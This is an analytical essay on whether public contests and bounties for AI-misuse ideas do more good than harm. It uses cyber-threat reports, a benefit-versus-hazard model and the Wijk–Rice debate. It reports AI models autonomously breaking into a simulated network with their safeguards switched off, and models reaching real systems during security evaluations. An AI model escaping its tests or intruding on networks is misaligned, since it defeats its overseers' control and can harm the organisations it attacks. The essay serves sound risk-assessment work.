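If the difficulty of carrying out an attack stops most attackers, a technology that makes it easier weakens that defence. The best recent evidence comes from computer crime. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency found attackers using AI agents with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. The agents worked faster than human attackers, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run.

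But the NCSC also said that none of the exploited weaknesses was "new or novel", and that ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Its chief executive said the threat was growing because attackers could now find and exploit large numbers of weaknesses that organisations could once leave unfixed without consequence. The agency's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without fundamentally changing their goals.

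This supports Schneier's claim that attackers don't need original ideas, since old ones worked well enough. But execution had become easier, which undermines his claim that it is the obstacle.

The change may go further than the November report suggests. A week later, the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described how two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network with fairly strong defences. The institute had not planted any route into the network, so the models had to find their own. They did so in every completed run, without human help. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs.

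AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so a criminal with an ordinary account would not get the same results. The test is better evidence of what attackers could do with a stolen model, or with a future open model of similar ability, than of what they can do today.

An attacker whose AI model can find ways to break into systems would learn little from a contest entry that describes one. An entry that identifies an unusual target could be more useful. For example, the attacker could learn from it that a particular kind of hospital supplier is badly protected and that many patients depend on it. The model could then do the technical work, which makes the idea more dangerous than it would be if the attack were hard to carry out.

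Defenders can also use AI, but not yet as freely as attackers. In September 2026 the NCSC's Dave Chismon warned that this imbalance would probably lead to more AI-enabled attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). At the time, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. The NCSC reported such a rise two months later, so an organiser who assessed the risk in the summer would have needed to reassess it by the autumn.

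### Why biology may be different

A patch can stop, or at least limit, most computer attacks. An idea for misusing AI in biology may be worse. A disease can spread far beyond the people an attacker first infects, so one successful idea could cause more harm than thousands of frauds. Defenders may also need months or years to develop and distribute a vaccine, while a software company can sometimes ship a fix in days.

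In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argue that biological information has increasingly replaced biological materials as the main security concern. They use disputes over research on mousepox, H5N1 bird flu and a botulinum toxin to argue that existing security methods handle such information badly. They recommend anticipating the hazard before the work begins, considering how much the information would help both good and bad actors, and disclosing it in the way that most disadvantages bad actors.

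The first recommendation is hard to apply to an idea contest, because a laboratory knows which experiment it is about to do, but an organiser doesn't know what strangers will send. The simplest solution is to exclude biology from open calls and refer people with biological ideas to a small group of specialists. This loses some entries, but developers already consider biological misuse, so a general contest is less likely to reveal something they have missed there.

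The third recommendation is easier to follow. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish point out that, for some ideas, telling one key researcher achieves almost all the benefit of sharing and avoids most of the risk. An organiser who receives a worrying idea about vaccine supply could call one person at the manufacturer instead of writing to every public health agency in Europe.

The history of al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo suggests that execution has been even harder in biology than in other fields. But al-Qaeda failed partly because it couldn't recruit the right scientist, and developers worry that a capable model could take over part of a scientist's role. This is why OpenAI's threshold concerns novices. If safeguards failed and models supplied much of the missing expertise, Schneier's argument would be much weaker in biology, where a mistake would do the most harm.

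### Wijk, Rice and the case for bounties

The same disagreement came up in interviews Patrick Levermore conducted in 2023 for Rethink Priorities. Hjalmar Wijk, a researcher at ARC Evals, which tested models for dangerous abilities, worried that bounty hunters looking for such abilities would share techniques that others could use. Wijk thought researchers should look into this more seriously.

Alex Rice, then the chief technology officer of HackerOne, replied that if a model can be used for something dangerous, well-resourced people with bad intentions will probably find it anyway. He argued that a bounty only makes it more likely that well-intentioned people find it first. Rice worked for a company that sells bounties, but the argument has a long record in software security.

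Rice's argument depends on two conditions that software flaws usually meet. Attackers must be likely to find the problem without help, and somebody must be able to fix it once a friendly person reports it. Levermore doubted that large models meet the second condition, because developers may find it harder to block a dangerous behaviour in a model than to fix a hole in a program. If a finding were serious enough, Levermore suggested, the developer could shut off access to the model until it had a fix. That would work for a model the developer hosts but not for one that people have already downloaded.

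The first condition is also doubtful for less capable attackers. A government's hackers may well find a technique on their own, but a teenager may find it only because somebody posted it. Rice could be right about government hackers and Wijk about less capable attackers.

They also discussed whether bounties train people who later turn to crime. Rice said this was exceptionally rare in hacking, and that criminal groups run their own training. Levermore found both sides plausible and was inclined to trust the software industry's experience. This seems reasonable for skills such as jailbreaking, which resemble hacking. The industry's experience is less reassuring for pure idea contests, which teach entrants few skills but encourage hundreds of people to spend a weekend thinking about how to hurt others.

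Levermore concluded that trials were worthwhile and carried little risk given what models could do in 2023, partly because an organiser can stop a trial at the first bad sign. But Levermore was "not confident" that bounties would stay worthwhile as models improved. More capable models could do more damage during a test, the findings would be more useful to criminals, and the benefit of discovering talented testers would shrink. Levermore compared the worst cases to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it.

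Levermore feared accidents because members of the public might be less careful than ARC Evals, which had used a closed virtual environment to test whether GPT-4 could copy itself. One such accident, a model getting out of a test, has since become more realistic. According to Martin, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. If models can get out of tests that professionals set up, an organiser shouldn't assume that amateurs will contain them.

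This risk applies only to demonstrations, though, because someone who just writes about a bank run can't accidentally start one. For the most capable models, a contest that accepts only text may now be safer than a bounty that requires proof, at least while the text stays private.

Levermore also considered whether trials of safety bounties might create an industry that nobody could stop. If that had seemed likely, Levermore would have considered opposing even trials, but it seemed unlikely in 2023, partly because bounties for finding bias in AI had not spread. Developers have since made safety bounties routine. Levermore recommended an annual review of whether the bounties are still safe, but such a review is harder to take seriously if the company has already announced next year's programme.

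### A simple model

The arguments so far can be combined into a rough calculation for a single workable idea, meaning one that a capable attacker could carry out.

The benefit is the chance that the call prevents an attack. It is b × d × s, where:

- b is the chance that somebody would have carried out the idea anyway
- d is the chance that the organiser acts on the idea
- s is the share of the risk that this action removes

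The hazard is the chance that the call causes an attack. It is q × u, where:

- q is the chance that the call brings the idea to a capable attacker who would not otherwise have had it
- u is the chance that this attacker uses it

Suppose b is 1%, d is 10% and s is 50%. The benefit is 0.01 × 0.10 × 0.50, or 0.05%. If q is 2% and u is 1%, the hazard is 0.02%, so the call does more good than harm. These values and the others in the table are invented, but they show which changes matter.

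| Situation | b | d | s | Benefit | q | u | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private entries | 1% | 10% | 50% | 0.05% | 2% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Published entries | 1% | 10% | 50% | 0.05% | 50% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Published entries, more follow-up | 1% | 50% | 50% | 0.25% | 50% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Private, very original idea | 0.1% | 10% | 50% | 0.005% | 2% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Private, three times as many ideas, same staff | 1% | 3.3% | 50% | 0.017% | 2% | 1% | 0.02% |
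| Private, cheaper execution | 5% | 10% | 50% | 0.25% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Private, cheaper execution, weaker defence | 5% | 10% | 10% | 0.05% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |

Publishing a workable idea in full makes the hazard 25 times as large. Publication might also help more defenders see the idea, but raising d to 50% isn't enough to offset the added hazard. Even if somebody acted on every idea, the benefit would only reach 0.5%, the same as the hazard. For publication to be worthwhile, the other values would have to be much better, for example because criminals were very likely to use the idea anyway. For a common fraud, b might be 90%, and then publication could easily be worthwhile.

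The number of ideas a contest collects doesn't change the ratio of attacks prevented to attacks caused, so long as the organiser follows up on the same share of ideas. With 600 workable ideas, the private contest prevents an average of 0.3 attacks and causes 0.12. With 6,000, it prevents 3 and causes 1.2. Critics and organisers therefore can't use the number of plots collected, on its own, to show that a contest did more harm than good or the reverse.

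In practice, the share of ideas that staff follow up tends to fall as more ideas come in. If staff can act on only 60 ideas, d is 10% with 600 workable ideas and 3.3% with 1,800, and the lower rate is enough to make the contest slightly harmful. Levitt's *Terrorism, Part II* describes how this happens among intelligence officers. They get into trouble after an attack only if no written report had warned of it, so they write a great many reports that nobody follows up. The same can happen in a contest if staff feel they have done their job once an idea is in the database.

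If hardly anybody would have thought of an idea, b is small, so there is little harm to prevent. In the table, the very original idea does four times as much harm as good. The organiser would have to act on 40% of such ideas to break even, compared with 4% of ordinary ones. So an organiser who asks for novel ideas needs to be especially good at both secrecy and follow-up, while one who collects familiar threats can be a little careless.

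This also clarifies what Wijk and Rice disagreed about. Rice thinks b is high because capable attackers find things without help, while Wijk is worried about q. Both can be right about the same idea, and then the result depends on d and s.

Chismon's warning about defenders is a better reason to reconsider a contest than the rise in attacks. If AI makes any given attacker five times as likely to succeed, b and u both rise fivefold, and so do the benefit and the hazard. The contest in the table is still worthwhile, though the stakes are higher. But if defenders fall behind, so that the organiser's warnings remove only 10% of the risk instead of 50%, the hazard is twice the benefit.

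### What the model leaves out

The model treats all attacks as equally bad. An attacker who sees a leaked list will probably choose one of the most harmful ideas on it, while an organiser may address those that are easiest to fix. If the average attack the call causes is ten times as deadly as the average one it prevents, the private contest in the first row does more harm than good.

It also doesn't account for attackers changing plans. Someone who can't attack one supplier may attack another, so protecting the first removes less risk than it seems to. This problem is worse if Levitt is right that terrorists have a "virtually infinite array" of simple strategies, because that reduces the benefit of taking one away as well as the hazard of giving them one more. Dey thought that most of the plots in the comments were nearly impossible to guard against at a reasonable cost, which implies that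 s is close to zero.

A repair also protects people if the idea leaks, so the hazard should be multiplied by 1 − d × s. This lowers the hazard by only 5% in the first row. In the third row, it lowers the hazard from 0.5% to 0.375%, which is still above the benefit.

The entries are also likely to leak together, because a thief who gets into the database gets all 600. An organiser may therefore go for years without trouble and then cause a great deal of harm in a day. The average hazard is the same as if each entry leaked independently, but the worst case is much worse. This is a good reason to store the most dangerous entries separately.

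A challenge can do good or harm regardless of any single idea it receives. Asking the question may draw attention to a kind of attack before anyone enters. An organiser may discover a talented researcher or persuade a government to take a risk seriously. A public outcry can also end a programme, whatever its merits. TechNewsWorld recounts that in 2003 the US Senate stopped a government project for an online market in predictions of terrorist and political events, and the official in charge, John Poindexter, resigned.

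An organiser can estimate d from its own records and s by asking the people it warned, but b, q and u are guesses about criminals. So the model is more useful for comparing two ways of running a contest than for deciding whether a contest is safe.

### The time between report and repair

A leak does the most damage before anyone has fixed the problem. If researchers privately report a serious flaw in software that runs on millions of websites, and news of it leaks a week before the fix is ready, anyone who hears the rumour knows roughly where to look.

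With AI agents, a week may be enough. According to Martin, the NCSC warned in November 2026 that attackers can now find in minutes a forgotten key or an unprotected interface that might once have gone unnoticed for years. Those weaknesses are simpler than a flaw deep inside a program, but a rumour of such a flaw makes it easier to find.

Even so, software is close to a best case, because a fix is on its way. Until it arrives, website owners can take their sites offline as a crude defence. A hospital that learns of a leaked way to interfere with its drug orders, by contrast, can't close its pharmacy for a week.

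A misuse idea may stay dangerous for years. Suppose an entry has a 0.1% chance of leaking each day. The chance that it leaks before the target fixes the problem is about 3% if the fix takes 30 days and about 67% if it takes three years. An organiser can reduce the daily risk with better security, but warning the right person in the first week may help more. If a problem has no realistic fix, the organiser should keep the full entry only if somebody has a specific use for it.

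The same reasoning suggests limiting the call to the kinds of idea that the organiser could pass to someone with the power to act. The organiser can list these before the call opens. If it has a contact at a payments company but none in aviation, for example, asking for ideas about aircraft would create a hazard with almost no chance of a benefit, however good the entries were.

### Whether any attack has followed a public call

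No public record appears to connect an attack to Schneier's contest, Levitt's post or any contest about AI misuse. This is mildly reassuring, especially for the two terrorism calls, because the hundreds of plots they drew have been public for nearly twenty years.

But the evidence is weak, because the danger could be fairly serious and still easily produce no known attack. Suppose that 100 of the 892 comments Schneier received were workable plots, and that each had a 0.5% chance of leading to an attack, as the model assumes for a published idea. The chance that no attack followed would be about 61%. If investigators could trace only one such attack in ten to its source, the chance of no known case would be about 95%.

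The lack of known cases is evidence against much larger risks. If each of the 100 plots had a 5% chance of causing an attack, and investigators always discovered where attackers got their ideas, the chance of finding no case would be less than 1%. Anyone who thinks public lists of plots are extremely dangerous has to explain why the best-known lists seem to have done so little harm.

Even when investigators catch an attacker, they have difficulty tracing where the idea came from. Many of the plots in the two blogs were simple enough for several people to invent separately, so an attack's resemblance to one of them is weak evidence of copying. Attackers also have no reason to keep notes on their reading. Historians know what al-Zawahiri wrote about public warnings only because a reporter happened to buy a computer that contained it.

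Attacks that an idea contest prevented are just as hard to find. OpenAI has not named any safeguard that came from its 2023 contest, and if a hospital quietly changes how it checks drug orders, nobody can count the attacks this prevents. An organiser can at least record whom it warned about each workable idea, how long the warning took, and what the recipient changed. After one or two contests, it would know d and have a decent estimate of s, the two values it can do most to improve.
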